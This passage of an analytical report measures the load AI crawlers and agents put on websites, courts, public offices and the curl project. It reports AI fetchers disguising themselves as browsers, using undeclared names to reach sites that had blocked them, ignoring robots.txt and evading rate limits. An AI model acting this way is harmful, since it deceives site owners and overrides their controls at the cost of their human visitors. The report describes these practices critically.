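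Agents in this experiment could win without getting the resource, because when it was overloaded, the agents that stayed away were scored as winners. At a capacity of one, the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, and agents that followed their forecasts and formed groups won 84% of the time. Johnson describes these agents as profiting while the system fails, but most of their wins came from going without the resource, which would hardly help a resident trying to use a jammed booking page.

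### How AI traffic displaces pages in a web cache

In both games, the problems arose because agents sought the same thing at once, whereas a web cache can perform worse because automated visitors request different content than other visitors do.

A cache keeps copies of web pages close to the people who read them. If it holds the page someone asks for, it sends the copy at once. If it doesn't (a "miss"), it has to fetch the page from the website's own server, so the reader waits longer and the site does more work. Space is limited, so caches commonly discard the page that has gone longest without a request. This suits human readers, who mostly want the same popular pages. AI crawlers, programs that collect web pages in bulk, also request pages that hardly anyone reads. Storing one of those pages can push a popular page out of the cache, and the next person who wants the popular page has to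 wait.

*Rethinking Web Cache Design for the AI Era* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) measured how AI traffic affects cache misses, using a prototype modelled on the system that serves Wikipedia and controlling the share of traffic that came from AI. According to the summary in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), the miss rate doubled when AI traffic reached 25% of requests and tripled at 100%.

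Suppose people make 1,000 requests to a website and 5% of them miss the cache, so the site's own server handles 50. If 333 AI requests are added, a quarter of the new total, and the overall miss rate doubles to 10%, the server handles 133 requests, about 2.7 times as many.

It is less clear how many of the extra misses delay people. If the AI requests miss 15% of the time, the rate for AI traffic alone, they account for 50 of the 133 misses, and misses for people have risen from 50 to 83. But if the AI requests miss 25% of the time, they account for all the extra misses, and people are no worse off unless the server itself slows down. The overall miss rate is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

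The effect outside the laboratory may be smaller. In *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*, Wildani and Ahmad compared hit rates with and without identifiable AI crawlers at one location in the network of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. The hit rate was clearly lower with the crawlers, but they called the impact "relatively limited". Wildani also worked on the prototype study, and Cloudflare sells tools for managing AI traffic, so neither had an obvious reason to understate the problem. Their first experiments suggest that different rules for discarding pages could give human readers the same hit rate with or without AI traffic. If further tests confirm this, much of the delay to readers comes from a software choice that cache operators can change.

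Most of this traffic comes from crawlers gathering training data, and only some of it from agents working for a particular person. Wildani and Ahmad modelled an agent that searches repeatedly to improve an answer and found that 70% to 100% of the pages it fetched in each round were new. Fetching so many new pages would strain a cache much as crawlers do, but the figure comes from a model rather than from measurements of real agents.

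Between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues built their own websites, asked commercial AI services questions about the pages and recorded every request that arrived. In one test, relevant to the idea of spreading agents out by telling each when to return, the server replied that it was unavailable and instructed the visitor to wait ten seconds. OpenAI's service tried again before the time was up, while Anthropic's stopped after one request, which at least limits the load on the server. xAI's service sent several overlapping requests, as it did even when nothing was wrong, with a median of six per question. Website owners who want agents to take turns may therefore have to enforce their instructions.

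In the same tests, all three services kept copies of pages they had fetched and used them to answer other customers' questions, which reduces the load. OpenAI reused copies for about half an hour, and the other two often did so for a day or more. A popular article may then get one request instead of hundreds. A booking page would benefit much less, because a half-hour-old list of free appointments is of little use.

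## Server logs: what AI traffic costs websites

A web server normally records each request as a line in its log. The line typically contains the visitor's IP address (the number of its internet connection), the time, the page requested, a code for the outcome, the number of bytes sent, and the user agent (a short text the visiting software sends to identify itself). It doesn't contain the reason for the visit, so website owners have to infer whether a request came from a person, a crawler or an agent.

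*terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) sorts AI visitors by purpose. Training crawlers collect text to build models, and search crawlers collect it for an index that may later send people to the site. Service-operated agents fetch pages while an AI service is answering a question. User-delegated agents work for a particular person and might use that person's newspaper subscription. Crawlers usually work ahead of time, whereas an agent has somebody waiting for the result.

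Many companies give their software a different name for each purpose. OpenAI uses ChatGPT-User for fetches triggered by a user's question and OAI-SearchBot for its search index. In *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) used such names to sort four weeks of requests to Glasp, their company's site, which has pages about many YouTube videos. They could separate assistants' fetches from search crawls, and both from visits by people who had followed a link in an assistant's answer.

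They counted a fetch only if Cloudflare, whose network delivers the site, had verified the sender. Nearly all of these fetches came from ChatGPT, under 0.2% came from Claude, and none came from Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity may still have visited without passing the check. According to Chowdhury, Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that Perplexity was using undeclared names to fetch pages from sites that had barred its declared crawler.

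xAI's fetches are even harder to recognise. Chen and colleagues could identify them only because they had put a tag in the address of every test page. The requests claimed to come from Safari or Chrome on a Mac and arrived from more than a thousand networks. Of 100 that the researchers checked by hand, only 38 came from hosting companies. An ordinary website owner would probably have taken many of the others for people.

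IP addresses don't reliably separate people from bots, since a university may put hundreds of people behind one address while a bot operator spreads its requests over thousands. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, had to revise its visitor numbers for March to August 2025. *Wikipedia: Bot traffic increasingly disguises itself as human*, an article on the German technology site heise online, reports that the foundation found a very large number of the visitors in May and June were bots built to pass as people.

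### Who follows robots.txt

Website owners can use a text file called robots.txt to list which parts of a site each named crawler may visit. The convention dates from 1994 and is voluntary, so the server still sends pages to a crawler that ignores the file. Because the rules apply to crawlers by name, they can't allow one purpose and forbid another when the same crawler serves both. Google's crawler, for example, collects pages for both its search engine and its AI products. Chowdhury puts Google's share of referral traffic at about 88%, so a site that blocks the crawler to keep its pages out of the AI products risks losing most of that traffic.

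In the tests by Chen and colleagues, 99.9% of page requests from Anthropic's fetcher came within an hour of a request for robots.txt. OpenAI's fetcher never requested the file. The researchers saw no request for it from xAI's fetcher either, but that fetcher's disguise would have made one hard to attribute. Because the test sites allowed all crawlers, the tests could show which fetchers read the file but not whether they would obey it, though a fetcher that never reads the file is unlikely to be following it.

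OpenAI argues in its public documentation that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person triggers each fetch. This is reasonable, since nobody expects a web browser to check robots.txt before opening a page. The comparison is weaker if the service keeps the page and uses it to answer other customers' questions, which a browser doesn't do.

That excuse does not apply to crawlers. Kim and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Chen and colleagues summarise, found that scrapers complied less with stricter robots.txt rules and that AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. In a 2025 presentation, Wikimedia described crawlers that follow links it has explicitly excluded and get around its rate limits. Some of the load comes from poor coordination, because several teams at one large company may download the same data without knowing about each other.

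### The load from one question

In the tests by Chen and colleagues, which supplied the address of a page with each question, OpenAI's and Anthropic's services normally sent one request to xAI's six. Errors from the test server changed the numbers:

| Server's response | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary server error | 3–8 requests | 1 | 5–7 |
| Page forbidden or missing | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |
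| Endless redirect | 1 redirect followed | 9 | 57–77 |

Overload is a common cause of server errors, so a service that responds to errors by sending more requests may add load when a site can least handle it.

A browser that already has a copy of a page can check whether the page has changed and download it again only if it has. None of the three services did this. xAI's service also downloaded all of a long page every time, although it used only the first half megabyte. At six requests per question, a site with a two-megabyte page would send about 12 megabytes for an answer based on half a megabyte.

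However, people rarely give an assistant the address of a page. They ask a question and let it search. Chen and colleagues report that *Are LLM Web Search Engines Sustainable?* (Sayyid-Ali, Khan and Bhatti, 2026) found that one question to ChatGPT or Claude can trigger 10 to 40 fetches. If those fetches go to 30 different sites, each site gets only one or two, so the figure is a better measure of the load on the web as a whole than of any one owner's bill.

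The search-optimisation firm RESONEO (2026) got a much lower number. Across more than 1,200 ChatGPT answers in July 2026, the assistant retrieved 58,000 addresses but opened only 760 of the pages, less than one per answer. For the rest, it worked from a title and about 200 characters of text from a search engine. Both findings could be right, because RESONEO counted pages that the model read, and a service may download pages that the model never sees. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's service downloaded file types it couldn't use. Still, the gap is wide enough that multiplying the number of questions by a fixed number of fetches would give a poor estimate of the load.

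Fetches for users are growing fast from a small base. Chen and colleagues report that they increased more than 15-fold on Cloudflare's network during 2025. But in July 2025, according to Chowdhury, Cloudflare attributed 79% of AI crawler requests to training and 17% to search, which leaves about 4% for everything else, including fetches for users. Fastly, a competitor, put fetches for users at about 20% of the AI bot traffic it saw in mid-2025. The two networks have different customers and may classify requests differently, so it is hard to say whether agents made about 4% of these requests or about 20%.

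### A small site and a very large one

The Community Science Institute in Ithaca, New York, publishes water-quality data for the region. Hoetzlein (2025), in *PROTECTING SMALL ORGANIZATIONS FROM AI BOTS WITH LOGRIP*, examined 20 days of the institute's logs and found over 150,000 page hits from all over the world. The institute complained that the traffic slowed the site for human visitors. It did not object to copying, since it encourages people to reuse its data and offers bulk downloads.

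Hoetzlein estimates that bots made 80% to 95% of the requests, based on patterns that people rarely produce, such as visits at regular intervals all day and night. Hoetzlein's detection software would have blocked 94% of the traffic, but this only weakly confirms the estimate because both rely on the same assumptions about how bots behave. By default, the software flags any address that makes more than 100 requests in a day, a limit that a school with one shared connection could easily exceed. Hoetzlein doesn't claim to know what the bots were for. They may have been collecting training data, building a search index or doing something unrelated to AI.

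The institute's traffic averages one request every 11 or 12 seconds, which most servers could handle if the requests arrived evenly. Bursts of requests, or pages that take a lot of computation to generate, probably caused the slowdowns. The median homepage that Chen and colleagues measured was 158 kilobytes. At that size, 150,000 pages come to about 24 gigabytes, which would cost $2.40 to send at an assumed price of ten cents a gigabyte. For a site like this, most of the harm is the time visitors lose and the hours somebody spends reading logs, which don't appear on the hosting bill.

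Wikimedia has far more capacity but has had similar trouble. In April 2025, it reported that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic (reprinted in The Signpost, 2025). By those figures, an average bot view generated about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a human view. One reason is that crawlers' requests more often miss Wikimedia's regional caches and go to its main data centres. The load hadn't eased by March 2026, when *New global API rate limits* (Tweed, 2026) called it "unsustainable" and announced limits on automated requests across Wikimedia's services.

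The cause is clearer in the case of the Wikidata Query Service, which lets researchers and developers search the database of facts behind Wikipedia. During an outage in May 2026, half of outside queries timed out and six servers gave answers based on data more than 20 hours old. Wikimedia's own record shows that timeouts returned to their usual level after engineers blocked requests matching the scrapers' signatures. That is good evidence that scrapers caused the timeouts.

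The evidence against any one company is weaker. In October 2026 Wikimedia announced that agents it linked to OpenAI had crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the service. It said only that this traffic "may have contributed" to the outage, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill, and Wikipedia's Donors Are Paying It* (2026).

A few million page requests would barely add to the load on Wikipedia itself, whose articles have averaged about 508 million human views a day over the past decade, according to the Pew Research Center. Database queries can do damage in much smaller numbers, because each one may search a large amount of data and the server often can't reuse the answer for the next visitor. A count that treats a query and a page view as one request each will miss that damage.

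In the April 2025 post that The Signpost reprinted, Wikimedia also said that publishers, open-source projects and many other websites were reporting similar problems.

### Two popular figures that don't measure server cost

Reports about AI traffic often quote the share of all web requests that come from bots. Imperva, a security company, put it at 51% in 2024 and just over 53% in 2025. Cloudflare counted only requests for HTML pages and got 57.5% in June 2026. Chowdhury warns that the two companies' figures aren't comparable and that neither set isolates AI agents. Automated traffic also includes search engines, price scrapers, uptime monitors and attempted break-ins.

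A total for all automated traffic reveals little about agents. Imperva's figure for the automated share of traffic rose from 51% to 53%, which means that automated traffic grew by about 8% if human traffic stayed constant. In the same year, fetches made for users of AI assistants grew more than 15-fold on Cloudflare's network. Both companies sell protection against bots, so they benefit when the problem looks large. Their counts may still be right, but outsiders can't easily check how they classify requests.

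Cloudflare also publishes a crawl-to-refer ratio, which is the number of HTML pages that a company's crawlers request for each visit it sends back to a website. Chowdhury gives these figures for mid-2026:

| Company | Pages crawled per visit referred |
|---|---|
| Google | about 5 |
| Perplexity | about 190 |
| OpenAI | high hundreds |
| Anthropic | about 4,600 in late June, below 2,000 in July |

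Anthropic's ratio had been as high as 286,000 in January 2025. The fall in mid-2026 came as the company split its traffic among crawlers with separate purposes, so some of the drop may reflect relabelling. The ratios can also be overstated, because visits from phone apps often don't show where they came from.

The ratio compares the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch from a website with the number of visitors the company sends back, so it is a poor measure of the load on the site's server. Suppose company A fetches 1,000 pages and sends one visitor, while company B fetches a million pages and sends 200,000 visitors. Company A's ratio is 1,000 and company B's is 5, but company B puts a thousand times as much load on the server. If company A sent two visitors instead of one, its ratio would halve, but the load from its crawling would stay the same.

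Lost visits can still hurt a site that depends on advertising. In March 2025 Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults and found they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to a Google results page with an AI summary, compared with 15% without one. The difference may partly reflect the kinds of question that produce a summary. Much of this loss resembles the canal owners' lost business in Pigou's example, because readers benefit from getting an answer sooner. Unlike the railways that took business from the canals, however, assistants depend on people continuing to write the pages they summarise.

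### What human visitors lose

Slow pages are the most direct harm to visitors, but defences against bots can also take up their time. Some sites now make every visitor pass a check before a page opens, such as a small computation by their browser. If the Community Science Institute added a three-second check to every page view, its human visitors would lose between 19 and 75 minutes a day in total, based on Hoetzlein's estimate of the share of bots. The check would save them time overall if it made pages load more than three seconds faster on average.

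Checks that sites use to keep out AI traffic also turn away some of the people AI assistants send to those sites. Watanabe and Nakayashiki found that the check in front of Glasp's pages stopped some of the visits that assistants had referred. Some of those visitors may have been bots, but others were probably people who had asked ChatGPT a question, clicked on the source and been unable to read it.

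Other restrictions block access altogether. Longpre and colleagues audited the robots.txt files of 14,000 web domains, in a study that Chowdhury describes. In April 2023, almost none of the files restricted AI crawlers. By April 2024, restrictions covered more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained domains. Longpre and colleagues warn that publishers who try to keep out commercial crawlers also block archives and researchers. Someone looking for an old news story in ten years may find that no archive saved it, a loss that server logs will not show.

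### When a fetch replaces a visit

Much of the traffic from agents serves people who might otherwise have opened the page themselves. An agent's fetch can put less load on a server than a human visit. A browser usually downloads a page's images, fonts and scripts along with its text, but none of the services that Chen and colleagues tested requested the test page's script file. Services reduce the load further when they reuse one copy of a page for many customers.

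*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent acting for a person should have the same access as that person, and that sites should limit how fast agents make requests instead of blocking them. This is a good argument for an agent that opens one article because its owner asked about it. It is weaker for an agent that opens thirty pages where its owner would have opened two, and it doesn't apply to a training crawler, which isn't fetching pages for a particular reader.

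Agents may also be more likely than people to visit obscure pages. Watanabe and Nakayashiki report that 57.8% of the Glasp pages ChatGPT fetched for its users had received no visit from Google's or Bing's crawler in the previous three to four weeks. If few people read those pages either, most of the fetches probably missed the cache. But users with unusual questions got answers that might have been hard to find through a search engine.

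It is also unclear how much assistants reduce visits to websites overall. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a study in which people who started using AI chatbots hardly changed their search habits for about five months, and then used traditional search engines 21.7% less. That figure is for searches per person, and their visits to websites may not have fallen by the same share.

Large sites can usually handle the extra requests at little cost. At the same assumed price of ten cents a gigabyte, sending a million pages of 158 kilobytes costs about $16. Some large sites can also charge their heaviest users. Wikimedia has sold access to Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and *Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026) says these deals could be read narrowly as cost recovery. The Community Science Institute would find it much harder to charge, because it gives its data away and often can't tell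 who is taking it.

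## Public service records: surges in claims, requests and lawsuits

Courts, benefit offices and councils know far more about the requests they get than website owners know about theirs, because they keep the text, date and decision, and often the time each case took. But they usually don't know whether the sender used AI.

Schmitz and colleagues have assembled the broadest collection of such records. They define agentic flooding as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a government service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents because most can now search the web, so the definition covers someone who asks ChatGPT to write an appeal and then submits it by hand. Nearly all their cases involve this kind of use. They found no clear sign yet of agents using government websites on their own.

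### From 2,288 services to 84 cases

The search covered 13 areas of government, from taxes to immigration, in 12 countries. A language model proposed 2,288 services that might be affected. Further AI calls researched each one and criticised the results, for up to five rounds, and a person reviewed every recommendation to keep or drop a case. A service entered the dataset only if it met three criteria:

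- There is a plausible, specific way in which AI could make requests to it cheaper.
- Official statements or other good sources describe a change in demand that fits this mechanism. Rising numbers alone are not enough.
- The government body itself, or a reputable outside source, attributes the change to AI.

The search found 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions, fewer than 4% of the candidates. It excluded most candidates because nobody had publicly blamed AI, so the low rate doesn't mean that the other services had no surges.

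Officials named AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources named it in the other 26. In 87% of cases, the mechanism was AI making text easier to produce. About 60% of cases involved more requests, 90% involved more complex ones, and half involved both. Courts and legal services were the largest group, with 19 cases. Other cases include objections to property valuations in the Netherlands, comments on British planning proposals, and AI-generated medical certificates in Brazilian claims for disability benefit.

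Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim. Only 25 of the cases include volume figures over time, and some of the surges they plotted began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They argue that any other explanation would require many officials to have made the same mistake independently, but officials read the same news about AI, and an overstretched agency may prefer to blame an outside cause rather than its own staffing or errors. Officials can also recognise a chatbot's style much more easily in a long letter than in a completed form, which may partly explain why text dominates the dataset.

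The strain on public services has been moderate so far. Signs of it include overworked staff, requests for bigger budgets and calls to loosen legal duties to reply, but earlier mass-comment campaigns caused more trouble.

### Which services are most exposed

Schmitz and colleagues also built a risk matrix, which rates a service on how likely a flood is and how much damage it would do. A flood is more likely if capable agents are widely available and can use the service's interface, if applying used to take a lot of effort, and if a successful applicant gains a lot. It does more damage if the service has little spare capacity, if the law requires staff to examine every request, or if its budget depends on many eligible people never applying.

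An appeal against a property valuation is vulnerable on nearly all of these counts. It can save the owner money, it used to take some expertise, and an official has to answer it. A pothole report is less vulnerable because it took only a minute even before AI, it earns the sender nothing, and the council can merge duplicates. In the near term, Schmitz and colleagues worry most about services that combine a financial reward with a difficult application, such as court claims and tax returns.

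The matrix is best used as a checklist. It draws on theory and past surges as well as the 84 cases, and nobody has yet tested whether its factors predict which services will receive a surge of filings.

### German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance. Schmitz and colleagues report that some of these courts largely attribute a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 to AI. The courts' own records show smaller increases in total cases. New cases rose by 8.2% in Saxony (Sächsisches Landessozialgericht, *Steigende Verfahrenszahlen an den Gerichten der Sächsischen Sozialgerichtsbarkeit*, 2026), 15% in Gelsenkirchen and almost 20% in Hesse. The 55% probably refers to urgent applications, which are requests for a provisional ruling from people who can't wait for a full case.

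Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) gives enough detail to separate the two:

| Duisburg social court | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lawsuits | 10,146 | 8,865 | 9,770 |
| New urgent applications | 861 | 705 | 1,080 |
| Cases closed | 11,772 | 11,275 | 10,375 |
| Cases open at year end | 13,479 | 10,831 | 11,305 |
| Judges (full-time equivalent) | 32.5 | 31.3 | 29.4 |

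Urgent applications rose by 53% in 2025, but from the lowest level in at least five years. Compared with 2021, urgent applications were up by 25% and total new cases were slightly down. New cases had also long been falling nationally. The German social welfare association VdK (2026) calculates that the social courts received 182,099 fewer new cases in 2024 than in 2010.

The backlog in Duisburg grew by 4.4%, but AI may not be the main reason, because the court lost about two full-time judges during the year. If they had stayed and closed cases at the 2025 average rate per judge, the court would have closed about 11,040 cases. It received 10,850, so the backlog would have shrunk slightly. The average lawsuit also ended sooner, after 13.65 months instead of 14.8, though that average leaves out many lawsuits from late 2025 that were still open.

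The court's president thinks that much of the jump in urgent applications comes from AI. The jump began in the second half of the year, and a striking number of applicants had no lawyer. Judges also repeatedly found very long submissions that cited invented rulings. This is good evidence that applicants used AI, but weaker evidence that they would not have applied without it. The same document mentions another cause, a regional authority's change to its rules for approving assistants for disabled children in nurseries. Urgent applications over social assistance doubled after the change, and many of them concerned these assistants.

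Other courts are unsure how much AI matters. Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) explains that people rarely label AI-written filings, so judges estimate from experience. They suspect AI in a considerable share of filings about basic income support, and less in areas such as pensions. If AI were driving the overall caseload, income support cases might be expected to grow faster than pension cases. In Duisburg, they grew by 8%, while pension cases grew by 14%. The social courts of Hesse (Hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit, 2026) point to economic strain and the cost of living as causes. According to a Bundestag document, the federal government told parliament in 2026 that it had no concrete findings of a current increase in AI-written filings.

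The surge has since grown. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports that urgent cases against job centres, which pay basic income support, rose by 125% in the first seven months of 2026 compared with the same months of 2025, while ordinary lawsuits rose by 19%. In Rath's interview *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (2026), the president of the Federal Social Court warns that AI-driven urgent cases could block the courts. Chatbots may well be suggesting urgent applications to people who had never heard of them. But people also file urgently when they can't pay the rent, and an advice group that Sell quotes blames job centres for making much harsher decisions.

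### People who sue without a lawyer in the United States

American federal courts have better data. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) uses records of more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about two decades, people without lawyers accounted for around 11% of cases. Their share was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of cases they brought reached 41,490, compared with an average of 23,210 before AI, while the number of cases with lawyers barely changed.

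The increase is mostly in types of case that people often brought without a lawyer even before AI, such as civil rights and foreclosure, with almost none in patent and securities cases. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year, including complaints written by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026.

Courts have more work because there are more cases and each one generates more paperwork. By mid-2025, docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events) from the first 180 days of these cases had risen by 158% per court. Entries per case rose by 38%, so most of the increase came from the higher number of cases. Entries per case also rose by 23% in cases with lawyers. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* describes a dispute in which a man used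 ChatGPT and Claude to add 50 filings to his complaint. Court staff had to read and catalogue each one before the judge dismissed the case.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy blame AI without testing other causes. Filings began rising in 2021, household debt has grown, and the federal government cut back its enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which left people to bring their own cases. Shah and Levy call their results descriptive, but they find the pattern hard to explain without AI.

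These data fit poorly with the debt explanation. People who fall behind on debts usually get sued, so the number of defendants without lawyers should have gone up. Instead, it fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896, while the number of plaintiffs without lawyers almost doubled. Weaker enforcement may explain part of the increase in 2025, but the share had already jumped in fiscal 2024, which ended before the change of government. AI therefore seems likely to be a substantial cause, although nobody can yet say how much of the increase it explains.

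### "AI clog" in Britain

In November 2026 the Guardian reported that British councils, courts, schools and MPs' offices were struggling with chatbot-written letters, a problem some call "AI clog". According to *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*, BriefTea's short summary of the report, one MP's caseworker thought AI had written about half of her office's emails. Local government lawyers said complaints that used to fill two pages were often ten times longer, and some reached 200 pages.

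These estimates come from people who do the work and are worth taking seriously, but they aren't measurements. The firmest number is Transport for London's record high of 4,769 information requests in a year. *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a longer summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts this at 5% above the previous peak, which is about 230 extra requests a year, or roughly one per working day. Any problem at Transport for London probably comes more from the length of the requests than from their number.

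The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) oversees Britain's freedom of information law. Its guidance, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says only that AI "may explain" the rise in requests at many public bodies in 2025. Staff told the regulator that AI-written requests can be long, repetitive and unclear about what the sender wants. If the sender also uses AI to answer follow-up questions, the exchange gets longer still. The guidance adds that using AI doesn't in itself make a request invalid.

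*Freedom of Information in the news* (Miller, 2026) describes an ICO poll in which about 12% of people said they had made an information request because an AI prompted them to. Across all British adults, that would be more than six million people, which looks far too high. Some respondents may have counted any question to a public body as an information request. An ICO director who presented the poll to MPs told them he couldn't say definitively that AI was behind the large rise in complaints to the regulator.

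### How to isolate the effect of AI

One promising study design compares services that accept free text with services that use fixed forms. Chatbots make it much easier to write a three-page appeal, but they save little effort on a form with ten boxes to tick. A recession or a change in benefit rules should affect both. Suppose free-text appeals to an agency rise by 50% after 2022 and its fixed-form requests rise by 15%. If the two had moved together in earlier years, the 35-percentage-point difference is an estimate of AI's effect.

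*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) applied a version of this idea to 12,842 complaints that people had filed in American federal courts without a lawyer, some on the courts' standard forms and others as free text. It scored each complaint on three features of AI prose: even sentence lengths, typical AI vocabulary and a wide range of words. After ChatGPT's release, the share with a high score rose by 13.9 percentage points among the free-text complaints and by 4.3 points among the forms.

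This supports the view that AI changed how people write complaints, but it doesn't show how many complaints AI added. Part of the gap may come from the measure, because a form's standard wording hides the writer's style. People could also choose between the two formats, so if AI led some of them to abandon the form, free-text complaints would rise even if the total stayed the same.

The best comparison would therefore use services where applicants can't choose the format, and would count requests instead of guessing who wrote them. The forms would also need to be restrictive, because a form with room for a long story evidently doesn't prevent people from using AI. Shah and Levy found that about 63% of the cases in their fast-growing group belonged to categories for which the courts publish a standard complaint form, compared with none in the slow-growing group. AI may also increase both kinds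 of request by telling people that they have a claim, in which case the comparison would understate AI's effect.

An agency could learn more from an experiment that replaces free text with structured questions in some offices before others, in random order. It could record the number of requests, staff minutes per request, the success rate and the wait for everyone else. Forms deter some people and speed up the work even without AI, so the agency would have to compare the results with those of similar changes before 2022. Data on staff minutes would be especially useful because most existing studies count requests or pages, not the cost of handling them.

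### Valid claims and wasted work

Many of the claims that reach these services are justified. In Germany, about a third of the lawsuits against job centres that ended in 2025 led to at least a partial correction, according to figures Sell quotes. If AI helps someone recover a benefit that an office wrongly refused, the judge's time is part of the cost of running the benefit properly, and the payment is a transfer, not an external cost.

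The overall success rate can be misleading here because it doesn't show how many of the *additional* claims succeed, which is what matters. In Saxony, 24.4% of court rulings on urgent applications in 2025 were at least partly successful, compared with 26.1% in 2024, according to the Sächsisches Landessozialgericht. Suppose a court used to grant 26 of 100 applications and now grants 36 of 150. The rate has fallen from 26% to 24%, but ten more people get help, and one in five of the 50 additional applications succeeds.

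The American results are also mixed. Shah and Levy looked at cases without a lawyer that ended within 180 days. Settlements, in which the plaintiff usually gets something, rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900 by mid-2025, and dismissals rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500. The mix of outcomes hardly changed. Cohen-Sasson, however, found that courts dismissed 61.1% of the free-text complaints that looked AI-written, compared with 53.6% of the others, even though the AI-like complaints cited more law. The AI-like complaints came more often from first-time plaintiffs, which may account for some of the difference. Cohen-Sasson adds that people can value a hearing even when they lose.

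Waste is easier to identify from the length of requests than from their number. If a council officer needs ten minutes to read a two-page complaint and an hour to read the same complaint spread over twenty pages, the extra pages waste fifty minutes whether or not the complaint is justified. AI can also save reading time. The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling* quotes a judge who often finds arguments clearer when AI has helped write them, despite some errors.

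NRV (2026), an association of German judges, warns that claimants may have to wait longer because courts must examine AI-written submissions as carefully as any others. So far, average case lengths don't show this. American cases take about as long as they did before the pandemic, and lawsuits in Duisburg took less time than before. Staff may be keeping up by working longer hours or giving each case less attention, neither of which these records measure. Any delays would probably affect people with ordinary lawsuits most, because judges have to deal with urgent applications first.

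Coase's point that harm has two sides also applies here. A claimant who uses a chatbot may delay other claimants, but the office would have prevented many of the disputes by deciding correctly the first time. Errors or omissions by the office accounted for 51% of the successful objections to German job centres' decisions in 2025.

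## Work imposed on maintainers, employers, reviewers and strangers

Volunteers who maintain free software, employers and professors can ignore messages or stop accepting them, whereas courts and benefit offices usually have to answer everyone who writes to them. Recipients lose time checking agents' work, and good submissions may then get less attention. If recipients stop accepting messages, people who never used an agent can no longer contact them that way either. No backlog builds up in that case, so the number of requests is an even poorer measure of the harm than it is for a court.

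### Bug reports at the curl project

Few recipients track how long the checking takes. Daniel Stenberg is an exception. He is the lead developer of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs on phones, cars and televisions. A team of seven checks reports of security flaws in it. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. About 20% of the reports that year were "AI slop", machine-written accounts of flaws that mostly did not exist, and only about 5% of all reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Some team members had perhaps three hours a week for curl, so one made-up report could use up all of that time.

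Since 2019, the project had paid more than $90,000 for genuine reports of 81 flaws. It stopped paying on 1 February 2026 to remove the incentive to submit junk, which also ended payments to skilled researchers.

By spring the junk had almost stopped, but the total kept rising. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%. By late May the project was getting more than one report a day, as he wrote in *The pressure* (2026). If a report still took as long to check as in 2025, the team's work changed roughly like this:

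| | First half of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a week | 2 | 7 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | 5% | 15% |
| Hours of checking per confirmed vulnerability | 30–240 | 10–80 |
| Hours of checking a week | 3–24 | 10.5–84 |

Better tools cut the work per confirmed flaw by two thirds, but total weekly work more than tripled. The true increase was probably larger, because good reports take longer to assess, according to Stenberg's slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). A maintainer can dismiss a report of an invented flaw if the function it describes doesn't exist, but has to test a detailed report about an odd combination of settings.

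When someone asked online why the quality had risen, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered that the tooling had changed. curl's decision to end payments may have put off some opportunists, but it can't explain why developers from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, described the same trend in an informal poll he ran.

The curl project received about ten new vulnerability reports a day on several days in October 2026, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October. It then told everyone to report vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public. Stenberg concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this doesn't reduce the work per report, but it lets more people share that work. It also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit each flaw, so people who use curl now bear some of the burden created by the large number of reports.

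In early November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, counted five confirmed vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three reports that weren't about bugs, and one whose suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned of. So 41 of the 45 reports contained something to fix, though mostly in situations that no user had run into. Two weeks later, eleven of the bugs were still outstanding. Another 25 findings came in the first week of December, and the team postponed them until after its next release, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 5 December 2026.

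curl volunteered for this scan, so the work it caused isn't an external cost. It does show how much cheaper it has become to produce a finding than to check one. Stenberg's slides quote an estimate from Contrast Security, a company that sells security software, about an AI scan of one large business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, which would take $128,000 of engineers' time to sort at half an hour each. That is about $400 of checking for every dollar of scanning.

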